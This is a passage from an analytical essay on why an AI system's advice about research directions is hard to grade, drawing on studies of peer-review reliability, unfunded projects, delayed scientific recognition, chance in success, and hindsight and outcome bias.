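Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment that they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, divided the senior reviewers by hand so that both groups covered the necessary expertise, and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both committees. Neither committee's reviews influenced the other's. The authors of these papers even had to write two separate replies to their reviewers. For 166 papers both committees reached a decision:

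| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26 percent. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed about 36 percent. Agreement on what to accept looks worse, since each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That figure is imprecise because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true overlap was between about 38 and 64 percent.

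The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Each average came from at least three reviewers, so the right comparison is with the reliability of averaged scores at the Norwegian funders, which was 0.50 to 0.65. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.55 for an average of three reviewers corresponds to about 0.29 for a single reviewer, which is also similar to the grant results.

Cortes and Lawrence get a higher figure with a different method. Their model divides each score into a part shared by all reviewers, a part that reflects the reviewer's general harshness, and a part specific to that reviewer's opinion of that paper. After removing harshness, they found that about half of the variance was shared, which they consider consistent with the correlation of 0.55. But if single reviewers shared half of their variance, averages of three should correlate at about 0.75. The observed correlation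 may be lower because discussion brought reviewers on the same committee closer together without bringing the two committees closer, as Carnes and Pier observed in grant panels.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. Correcting for noise in the scores would raise the correlation only to about 0.11, even if reliability among the accepted papers was as low as 0.20.

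Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680 of them, many in other leading venues. For these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. That may be right, but range restriction would also lower the correlation among the accepted papers. And if researchers abandoned the 584 missing papers because the work was poor, the correlation of 0.22 understates how well the reviewers judged the rejected papers.

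The conference also asked reviewers to mark each paper as either potentially having a major impact or unlikely to have much. Among accepted papers, this mark correlated with citations at 0.16, which is weak but better than the main score, and the two committees' marks correlated with each other at only 0.27. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. An AI system trained to predict citations from such data might learn more about clear writing than about which research is worth doing.

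### The outcomes nobody sees

A rejected proposal has usually produced nothing yet, and if nobody pays for the work, there will be no papers to look up seven years later. This is the selective labels problem, where outcomes exist only for the options that somebody chose to pursue.

Lindner and Nakamura's data show how lopsided the resulting record is. In the table below, a score of 20 or better counts as a panel recommendation. The counts of funded applications are theirs, but the split of unfunded applications by score is a rough estimate based on the funding rates they report.

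| | NIH funded the project | NIH did not fund the project |
|---|---|---|
| Panel recommended it | 5,655 applications. Results visible, with the grant's help | About 1,100 applications. **Empty: no results from the grant** |
| Panel did not recommend it | 1,175 applications. Results visible, but staff chose these exceptions and often altered them | About 31,400 applications. **Empty: no results from the grant** |

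The NIH funded about 83 percent of the proposals that panels recommended, but less than 4 percent of those they rejected. In each of those few cases, somebody with access to the file thought the panel's score was misleading. A laboratory using an AI system would have the same problem. A director who overrules the system once in thirty decisions probably has a particular reason for doing so, and those few cases will not be typical of the system's refusals.

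Because of the empty cells, a high success rate does not show whether the adviser chose better than chance. Suppose an adviser recommends ten of 100 directions, the laboratory pursues only those ten, and six succeed. The laboratory would have the same record whether five or 54 of the other 90 would have succeeded. With five, the adviser has found more than half of the good directions in a tenth of the list. With 54, the success rate among the rejected directions would also have been 60 percent, and choosing ten at random would have worked as well on average.

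A pairwise call has the same gap. Even if the bacteriophages work, the compounds might have worked sooner and for half the money.

The larger NIH analysis extrapolates from funded grants to rejected proposals. Among funded grants, better scores went with more high-impact papers, and the relationship was steepest for the very best scores, so it seems unlikely that the panels were systematically rejecting the most promising work. That is a reasonable guess about an ordinary rejected proposal, but it is less convincing for an unusual one, which may have scored poorly for reasons that did not apply to any funded grant.

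Some of the missing results can be recovered. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, along with the lines of research behind them. The rest continue in some form, but tracing them takes a search like the one Cortes and Lawrence carried out for papers. If an evaluator finds that a rejected direction succeeded elsewhere, that is valuable evidence against the adviser, but finding no such success is much weaker evidence in the adviser's favour.

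### Advice that helps itself come true

The top left cell of the table is also a problem because an adviser can help to bring about the confirming evidence, as the New York physician did when he infected his patients with typhoid. Advice can attract money and people to a research direction, and their papers then collect citations.

Suppose bacteriophages and the compounds are equally promising, but an influential adviser prefers bacteriophages, so ten groups study them and only two study the compounds. Each group publishes three papers a year, and each paper cites five earlier papers from its own direction. Bacteriophage research will collect 150 of these citations a year and the compounds 30, which will make the adviser look right. Comparing citations per paper corrects for this in this simple case, because the figure is the same for both directions. It would not be enough if the larger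 field also attracted better students, built better equipment, or got its papers into more prominent journals.

The larger NIH analysis included only funded projects, so having a grant cannot explain the differences between them, but the size of the grant still might. Lindner and Nakamura found that grants with worse scores had deeper budget cuts. Among 6,873 heart and lung grants from the NIH, better scores again went with larger budgets, and a grant's score was not associated with the number of highly cited papers it produced per million dollars. Dividing by money may overcorrect, since a project's ambition can itself make it expensive. But it remains unclear how much of the panels' apparent foresight was due to the extra money.

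There is also evidence that a single grant makes less difference than one might fear. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) cites earlier studies in which applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off went on to be about equally productive, perhaps because the rejected applicants found money elsewhere. However, those studies track scientists rather than research directions. A scientist who loses a grant for bacteriophage work can stay productive by switching to another topic, even if the bacteriophage work ends.

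### What natural experiments recover

Sometimes an outside event brings money to projects that a funder had already turned down. In February 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a stimulus package, gave the NIH an extra 10.4 billion dollars to spend within two years. The agency used part of it to fund applications that had scored well but missed the payline. The applicants had not known this money would be available when they applied. Without the stimulus, these projects would have had scores but no results from NIH funding.

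Park and colleagues compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that the NIH had funded through its regular budget under the same calls for proposals. They measured a project's impact by the citations to its most cited paper. The stimulus projects had 9.9 percent less impact, or 13.8 percent less per dollar. They were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5 percent of the sample, but no more likely to produce nothing. The stimulus projects had started later on average, but the gap did not shrink when Park and colleagues compared only projects that began in the same five months.

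The NIH's first choices were a little more productive than its near misses, but most of the near misses also published. A rejection close to the payline is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether a project will produce worthwhile results.

Almost all of the difference came from the NIH's standard research grants. For its smaller pilot and exploratory grants, Park and colleagues found no clear gap between regular and stimulus projects. Either the NIH cannot tell which exploratory proposals are better, or it deliberately does not select them on expected results, and the data fit both explanations. Of the NIH's decisions on these grants, those on exploratory grants are closest to choosing a research direction, because the grants are meant for finding out whether a line of work is worth pursuing.

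When Park and colleagues adjusted for features of the projects and investigators, such as team size, past grants and the institution's record, the gap nearly disappeared. They suggest that the NIH may have had little insight beyond what could be inferred from those features. This appears to conflict with the larger NIH analysis, in which most of the association survived similar adjustments. But Park and colleagues measured team size by counting the authors on the papers each project later published. A project with more papers will usually have more authors, so adjusting for this number removes part of the outcome. Their comparison was also coarser because, without the panels' scores, they could only sort projects into two groups.

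Other features of the stimulus limit what we can learn from it. NIH staff still chose which near misses to rescue. At the institute for heart, lung and blood research, they asked applicants to cut four- or five-year plans to two years, which would have handicapped the rescued projects whatever their merit. The comparison is also with all regular projects, including the outstanding ones, and a comparison with projects that had only just qualified for funding would be more informative. The most important limit is that every rescued project already had a good score, so we still don't know what most of the 31,400 rejected proposals would have produced.

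### Which proposals end up in the empty cells

Refusals damage the record more when panels' mistakes are systematic rather than random, and an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests that they are systematic. The researchers worked with a US medical school to run a real grant competition for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators, who were also researchers, did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

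Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise, with a gap of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant pairings. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the distance itself must have caused this difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's faults. An AI system's advice would therefore tend to look worse to a panel of specialists than to researchers in neighbouring fields, whether or not it was right.

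Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount. Scores rose with novelty at first and fell only when proposals departed a long way from existing work, so the evaluators did not dislike new ideas as such. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, estimated that each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of that drop.

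The evidence about novelty is weaker than the evidence about expertise. Experimenters can assign evaluators at random, but they can't change a proposal's novelty without changing other things about it. Boudreau and colleagues also had no measure of how good the proposals were, and they acknowledge that very novel ideas might turn out worse on average, in which case the evaluators would have been right to score them lower.

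Grant records cannot easily show whether the penalty for novelty is justified, because if panels turn down the most novel proposals, few of those proposals will produce results. An AI system that learns from funded projects will then have few examples of unusual directions and may well copy the reviewers' caution. If that caution is mistaken, the system's later record would not reveal it, since a laboratory that followed its advice would not pursue those directions either. The few novel projects that are funded could still look like failures in a five-year citation count, because novel papers often take longer to gain recognition.

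## How long ideas wait for vindication and what the wait depends on

Researchers have measured how long ideas take to earn citations, win prizes or lead to new medical treatments. Their estimates range from a few years to a century, partly because the studies use different start and end points.

### Papers that sleep for decades

Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if it attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations. Earlier studies identified these papers using arbitrary thresholds, such as a minimum number of years with few citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by calculating a "beauty coefficient" for 22,379,244 papers in the natural and social sciences.

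The calculation compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year. For every year up to the peak, one subtracts the actual citations from the height of the line, then divides by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient B is the sum:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t from 0 to the peak year

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, and ℓ_t is the height of the line. Suppose a paper has no citations for four years and then ten:

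| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Gap divided by max(1, citations) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 15. A paper whose citations grow steadily, with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, stays on its line, so its coefficient is 0.

The coefficient grows with both the length of the wait and the size of the burst. A paper with no citations until its fortieth year, when it gets 10, scores 195, and so does a paper with none until its fourth year, when it gets 130. Ke and colleagues therefore date the awakening separately, as the year when the citation curve is furthest from the line. For the 15 papers with the highest coefficients, the awakening came between 46 and 101 years after publication, with a median of 67.

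One of the 15 is a 1958 paper by Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, when chemists wanted a way to produce large quantities of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists had isolated a few years earlier. Another is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, whose citations did not rise sharply until 1994. Einstein was already famous in 1935, and Ke and colleagues suggest that a premature topic can fail to catch on despite its authors' fame.

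Delayed recognition often comes from outside a paper's field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80 percent received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Specialists in a paper's own field might therefore be the wrong people to judge whether the work was worthwhile.

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because the coefficients form a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and extreme ones. But much of that range is undramatic. Only about one paper in 100 scored above 33, roughly the score of a paper that gets no citations for eight years and then ten in the next. Studies with stricter definitions find very few cases. Of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found only 52, about one in 19,000, that averaged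 at least five citations a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance at about one in a thousand for medical papers that start with few or no citations.

These figures are for single papers, and a research direction may include hundreds. Even so, if nobody has shown interest in an adviser's recommended direction after five years, famous sleeping beauties are a weak defence of it, because far more long-ignored work stays ignored than eventually succeeds.

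### Delays to prizes and treatments

A Nobel Prize is among the clearest signs of vindication in science. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between the publication of prizewinning work and the award.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Physiology or Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded within 10 years, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Awarded within 10 years, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
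| Awarded after more than 20 years, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Awarded after more than 20 years, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

Becattini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that groundbreaking discoveries have become rarer. They also consider the opposite, that important discoveries have become more common and the committees have a backlog. Each prize can reward only one or two discoveries a year, so a backlog would lengthen the delay even if every field accepted its discoveries as quickly as before. The time from discovery to prize is therefore an upper limit on the wait for vindication, and the actual wait is sometimes much shorter.

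The length of the wait also depends on where counting starts. Peter Higgs and François Englert shared the 2013 physics prize for theoretical work from the 1960s, so Becattini and colleagues count about half a century. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) counts from when a discovery is complete. For a predicted particle, that would mean its first observation, which for the Higgs boson came in 2012, one year before the prize. By this measure, when scientists observed something before they understood it, the Nobel committees took more than twice as long to reward the discovery as when scientists had predicted it first. The prediction seems to prepare people to accept the result. But the shorter figure leaves out the time between prediction and observation, and an adviser who had recommended the search would have had to wait that whole time.

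In medicine, Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* describes a 2008 analysis by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. They took treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had found effective between 1990 and 2004, and traced each back to its first description in a journal or patent. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half ran from 14 to 44 years.

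Later studies contradicted some of the famous results or found weaker effects. The treatments with those results had waited a median of 44 years for them, against 17 for the rest, so a long wait did not mean that a treatment was profound. Vitamin E and oestrogen, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed implausibly large benefits for them. An evaluator who marked a call as vindicated when the famous study appeared would sometimes have had to reverse the mark a few years later.

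The median of 24 years also covers only treatments that succeeded. The same analysis cites an earlier study of 101 very promising claims published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and one of those was in wide use. According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, only a quarter of such papers had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Some of the others may still succeed. If the typical successful idea needs 24 years, more than half of the eventual successes may be unfinished at year 20, though the time elapsed is not enough to identify them.

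Other studies report very different figures because they time different parts of the process. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* collects many of these figures, and *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* adds a recent one for cancer treatment in Germany.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First publication of a statistical technique | The technique is highly cited | 4 to 6 years |
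| Publication of a trial of a heart attack treatment | A guideline or recommendation includes it | 6 to 13 years |
| First human trial of a cancer treatment | A German guideline recommends it | About 9 years on average |
| First description of a treatment | A very highly cited study finds it effective | Median 24 years |
| Research that made a drug possible | The drug reaches the market | Mean 28 years, range 11 to 67 |

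*How long does biomedical research take?* points out that three studies found the same average of 17 years but measured different, partly overlapping parts of the research process. Advice on direction comes early in that process, so the longer delays in the table are usually the relevant ones.

### Why novel work starts slowly

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, compared novel papers with conventional ones. They searched the references of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, such as a journal of soil chemistry and one of computer vision. A pair counted for more if the two journals belonged to distant areas of research. Only 11 percent of the articles cited a new pair. Wang and colleagues called the top 1 percent of each field by this measure highly novel.

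In the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited 1 percent of their field. From the fourth year they were more likely, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a clear advantage. After 14 years, highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of reaching the top 1 percent.

The length of the evaluation window can reverse the ranking of two advisers. If one favours conventional work and the other novel work, the first may look better after three years and the second after ten. As with the sleeping beauties, much of the later recognition of novel work came from other fields.

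The advantage is real but small for any single recommendation. Odds that are 40 percent higher raise a chance of about 1 in 100 to about 1.4 in 100. Novel papers also varied more in their citation counts. A laboratory with one novel project would most likely still have no hit after 14 years. Unusual combinations of cited journals are also only a rough measure of novelty, since an original paper can cite the same journals as everyone else.

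### Three directions, scored at 5, 10, 20 and 40 years

Average waiting times do not explain why vindication is delayed, and the reasons differ across three well-known cases. For each case, suppose an adviser had recommended the direction at the start and an evaluator had checked on it after 5, 10, 20 and 40 years.

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, and to fossils of the same land animals on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists were unconvinced, partly because he could not explain what would push a continent through solid rock. They accepted the idea in the 1960s, after ships surveying the ocean floor found matching magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. The stripes made sense if new floor was forming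 at the ridges and spreading outwards.

**Continental drift needed new evidence**, and an adviser who backed it in 1912 would have scored badly at all four checks. More fossils would probably not have changed the result. The new evidence came partly from magnetometers towed behind ships, which grew out of wartime work on detecting submarines. No geological laboratory could have planned for that in 1912. Even in the 1960s, the adviser's reasons would have received mixed marks. The continents do move, but much more slowly than Wegener estimated and not because of the forces he proposed.

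Neural networks had a less even record. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that adjusts its connections in response to examples. A recommendation to work on neural networks would have looked shrewd five years later, since the US military was funding such research. Doubts were growing after ten years, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple perceptrons could not do. After 20 years most AI researchers worked on programs with explicit rules and symbols instead. After 40 years banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, but many machine learning researchers preferred other methods. Opinion shifted decisively after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up.

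AlexNet resembled networks from the late 1980s and differed mostly in its hardware and data. Its developers trained it on two graphics processors, chips made for video games, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

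The argument is convincing for neural networks because people have now seen them run on suitable machines. It is much harder to apply to ideas that never had them, since supporters of any failed direction can blame the hardware. The lottery also affects current choices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. If that happened, an adviser who recommended transformers would look right whether or not the alternatives were better.

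The third history begins in 1990, when researchers injected messenger RNA into the muscles of mice. Messenger RNA carries the instructions cells use to make proteins, and the muscles made the protein that the injected RNA encoded. This suggested that a vaccine could get the body to make a harmless piece of a virus. But the RNA broke down quickly, was hard to get into cells and caused inflammation. The approach still had few backers after five years and after ten. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of RNA's building blocks prevented much of the inflammation, and other researchers learned to wrap RNA in tiny particles of fat. After 20 years several companies were working on the technique, but no one had a licensed vaccine.

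When Covid-19 arrived, governments committed billions of dollars before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus spread so fast that large trials gave answers within months. Regulators authorised the first two messenger-RNA vaccines in December 2020. But money and urgency were not enough without the right technique. CureVac, which used unmodified RNA, reported in 2021 that its vaccine was only 48 percent effective, against more than 90 percent in the trials of the first two. CureVac also used a low dose, and newer variants of the virus were circulating during its trial, so the unmodified RNA may not explain the whole difference.

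| Direction and start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Wide acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift, 1912 | Little support | Disputed | Most geologists reject it | Still a minority view | Late 1960s, after about 55 years |
| Neural networks, 1958 | Promising | In doubt | Largely abandoned | Useful but out of favour | After 2012, about 54 years |
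| Messenger-RNA vaccines, 1990 | Results in animals, few backers | Few backers | Companies active, no licensed vaccine | Not due until 2030 | From 2020, after 30 years |

An adviser who had told the laboratory to avoid all three would have had a perfect record after 20 years. The three are famous because they succeeded, so an evaluator cannot use them to estimate how often such caution is right. But they do show that the score at any one check can be misleading in either direction. Neural networks looked better after five years than after 20, so a later check is not always closer to the final verdict.

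### How much depends on chance

Nobody can test how neural networks would have fared without video games, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, could run a small music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

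All the songs started with no downloads in every world, and people were assigned to worlds at random. A song's popularity among people who chose independently served as a measure of its quality. In the worlds with download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

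Salganik and colleagues conclude that when people influence each other, no one can predict success beyond a certain limit, however skilled they are. Suppose the better of two research directions would win in six of eight parallel worlds. If an adviser always recommended the better direction, it would still lose a quarter of the time, and the laboratory would see the outcome in only one world.

Science differs from pop music because an idea's success also depends on experimental results. Early enthusiasm can't make an ineffective vaccine prevent infections. The music experiment is a better model for the years before decisive evidence arrives, when researchers choose what to work on partly by looking at what others are working on. It also fits shortlisted directions better than directions of very unequal quality, because chance had the most effect on the ranking of songs in the middle.

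Scientists' careers offer another way to estimate the role of chance. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they publish more papers then. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in other creative careers.

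Sinatra and colleagues attribute a paper's success to both the scientist and luck. In their model, a paper's citations after ten years equal Q × p, where Q is the scientist's fixed ability and p is the project's potential, drawn at random each time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances can be compared: 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p. Lasting differences between scientists account for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or about 18 percent, of the variance in log citations between papers. This share is calculated in the same way as an intraclass correlation (ICC), and it is about as low as the reliability of a single grant reviewer.

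The other 82 percent is not necessarily luck. The model treats the choice of project as a random draw, but p is whatever remains after allowing for a scientist's usual level. A scientist could have a high Q by consistently choosing good projects, or by choosing at random and carrying everything out brilliantly, so the model cannot separate research taste from execution. It also doesn't show whether a good adviser could have seen that a particular project was promising.

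The model itself is disputed. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) lets a person's ability rise for a time, which would make their best works cluster together. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent might not be needed to explain differences between scientists. In its alternative model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations collect more. If that is right, even the 18 percent may partly reflect earlier luck.

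Chance can also remove an obstacle to new ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when one of its most eminent researchers dies early. The star's collaborators then publish less in the field, while other scientists publish markedly more. In an earlier version of the paper, covering the subfields of 452 life scientists, the average increase among non-collaborators was 8.6 percent, and the additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

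The timing of an early death usually has nothing to do with whether a rival idea is ready, so these deaths work somewhat like an experiment. They suggest that a star scientist's presence, rather than a lack of evidence or equipment, had delayed some productive work. An adviser who recommended that work five years before the death would have looked worse than one who recommended it just after. The effect is modest, though, and a rise in publications does not show whether the star had kept newcomers out or newcomers had thought the field was taken.

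### Discoveries that several people make at once

Some scholars have also long argued that discoveries depend little on chance or on particular people. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at almost the same time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) noted that Ogburn and Thomas had listed about 150 such cases by 1922. He argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He added that scholars had independently arrived at this idea many times.

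All three histories contain what Merton called multiples, discoveries made separately by more than one person or group. The American geologist Frank Taylor proposed that continents move shortly before Wegener did. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks with many layers. Two teams announced successful messenger-RNA vaccines one week apart in November 2020.

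If Merton is right, good advice mostly brings forward a result that would have come anyway. Suppose bacteriophage treatment would become routine in 2045 without the laboratory and in 2041 with it. The adviser then deserves credit for making the treatment routine four years earlier, which could save many lives, but not for the treatment itself. A record that lists the advice as a success would not distinguish between the two.

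Lists of multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, do not show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he tentatively puts simultaneous discovery at 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries, and the chance that somebody reinvents a given invention within ten years at perhaps 8 percent. Both rates are far lower than one would expect if multiples were the norm.

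Merton argued, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, that scientists hurry to publish because they fear others will get there first. He concluded that many discoveries that seem unique would have been made by several people if the first publication had not stopped the others. This must be true of some discoveries, so the measured rates of multiple discovery are probably too low. But the argument is very hard to test, because it can explain away any discovery that only one person made, and once a result is public no one can observe how long others would have taken to reach it.

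The evidence for chance and the evidence for inevitability are also partly about different things. The music experiment tested whether a crowd takes up an idea, not whether someone has it in the first place, which is what independent discoveries of the same idea are evidence about. Taylor and Wegener both proposed that continents move, but geologists still took half a century to agree. An idea may be almost certain to occur to somebody, while the date of its acceptance depends on outside developments such as submarines, video games or a pandemic.

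### A good direction at the wrong time

A research direction can be good in the sense that the field eventually accepts it, or in the sense that it was worth pursuing at the time, compared with starting later or spending the money on something else. An evaluator who marks a call as right or wrong has to decide which sense to use. Vindication establishes the first but often leaves the second open.

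Continental drift was a good direction in 1912, but a laboratory that started on it then would have spent decades without the instruments to settle the question. Messenger-RNA vaccines were a better choice in 1990, despite the long wait, because the main obstacles were technical and people working on the problem could remove them. If nobody had studied how to stop RNA causing inflammation, the vaccines would probably not have been ready in 2020, however much money governments offered.

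Neural networks fall between the two. Waiting for graphics processors would have taken fewer resources than working for years without them, and an adviser in 1970 could reasonably have recommended other work. But AlexNet relied on methods that a few researchers had worked out in the 1980s and 1990s. If everyone had waited for the hardware, far fewer of those methods would have been ready when it arrived. A research direction can be a poor choice for most laboratories at a given time and still be worth pursuing at a few.

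An adviser can make advice about timing easier to check by naming the condition a research direction needs in order to succeed. The advice "Fund bacteriophages" may take decades to assess. "Fund bacteriophages now, because it has become cheap to find a virus that matches a patient's infection" adds a claim that can be checked much sooner. If that claim is false, the timing was poorly judged even if the treatment eventually succeeds.

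Bacteriophages have already been through one such cycle. Frederick Twort and Félix d'Hérelle discovered them independently in the 1910s, and d'Hérelle was treating patients with dysentery by 1919. Companies then sold bacteriophage preparations until antibiotics displaced them in most Western countries in the 1940s. Doctors in Soviet Georgia kept using them, and the spread of resistant bacteria has since revived interest elsewhere. An adviser who recommended bacteriophages in 1919 would have looked right after ten years and wrong after 40, and the question is still open more than a century later. The director has six years of funding to assign. If a technique that doesn't exist yet makes the treatment routine in 2050, the AI system may still have given this laboratory bad advice, even though it was right about bacteriophages.

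## How hindsight distorts the record

Suppose that in 2050 bacteriophage treatment is routine, and someone opens the director's archived file to grade the AI system's advice. The grader knows the outcome, which was not available to the director or the system when the advice was given. Psychologists have found that knowing the outcome changes people's judgment in ways they have trouble noticing or undoing.

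### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group learned nothing about the result. The other four each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of these groups got a false ending.

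| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students who knew no ending | Average probability from students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The false endings seemed more predictable too. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and the probability rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect on the odds was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. The success of an idea that most experts dismissed may therefore look most obvious afterwards.

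The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A grader in 2050 may likewise see one paragraph in the old file as the decisive argument, even though nobody could have picked it out at the time.

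Learning from an outcome can be reasonable, and Fischhoff acknowledges that a Gurkha victory could teach a reader something about how such wars tend to go. He therefore told 80 other students the endings but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, not clearly better than the earlier 10.8. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, so a director's memory of what an adviser said can't replace the written file.

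Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, the later one in 2025. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the case for it does not depend on those experiments. But an evaluator shouldn't treat 10.8 points as a fixed amount to subtract from a grader's estimates.

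### Outcome bias

Even a grader who knows the exact odds of success may be swayed by the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

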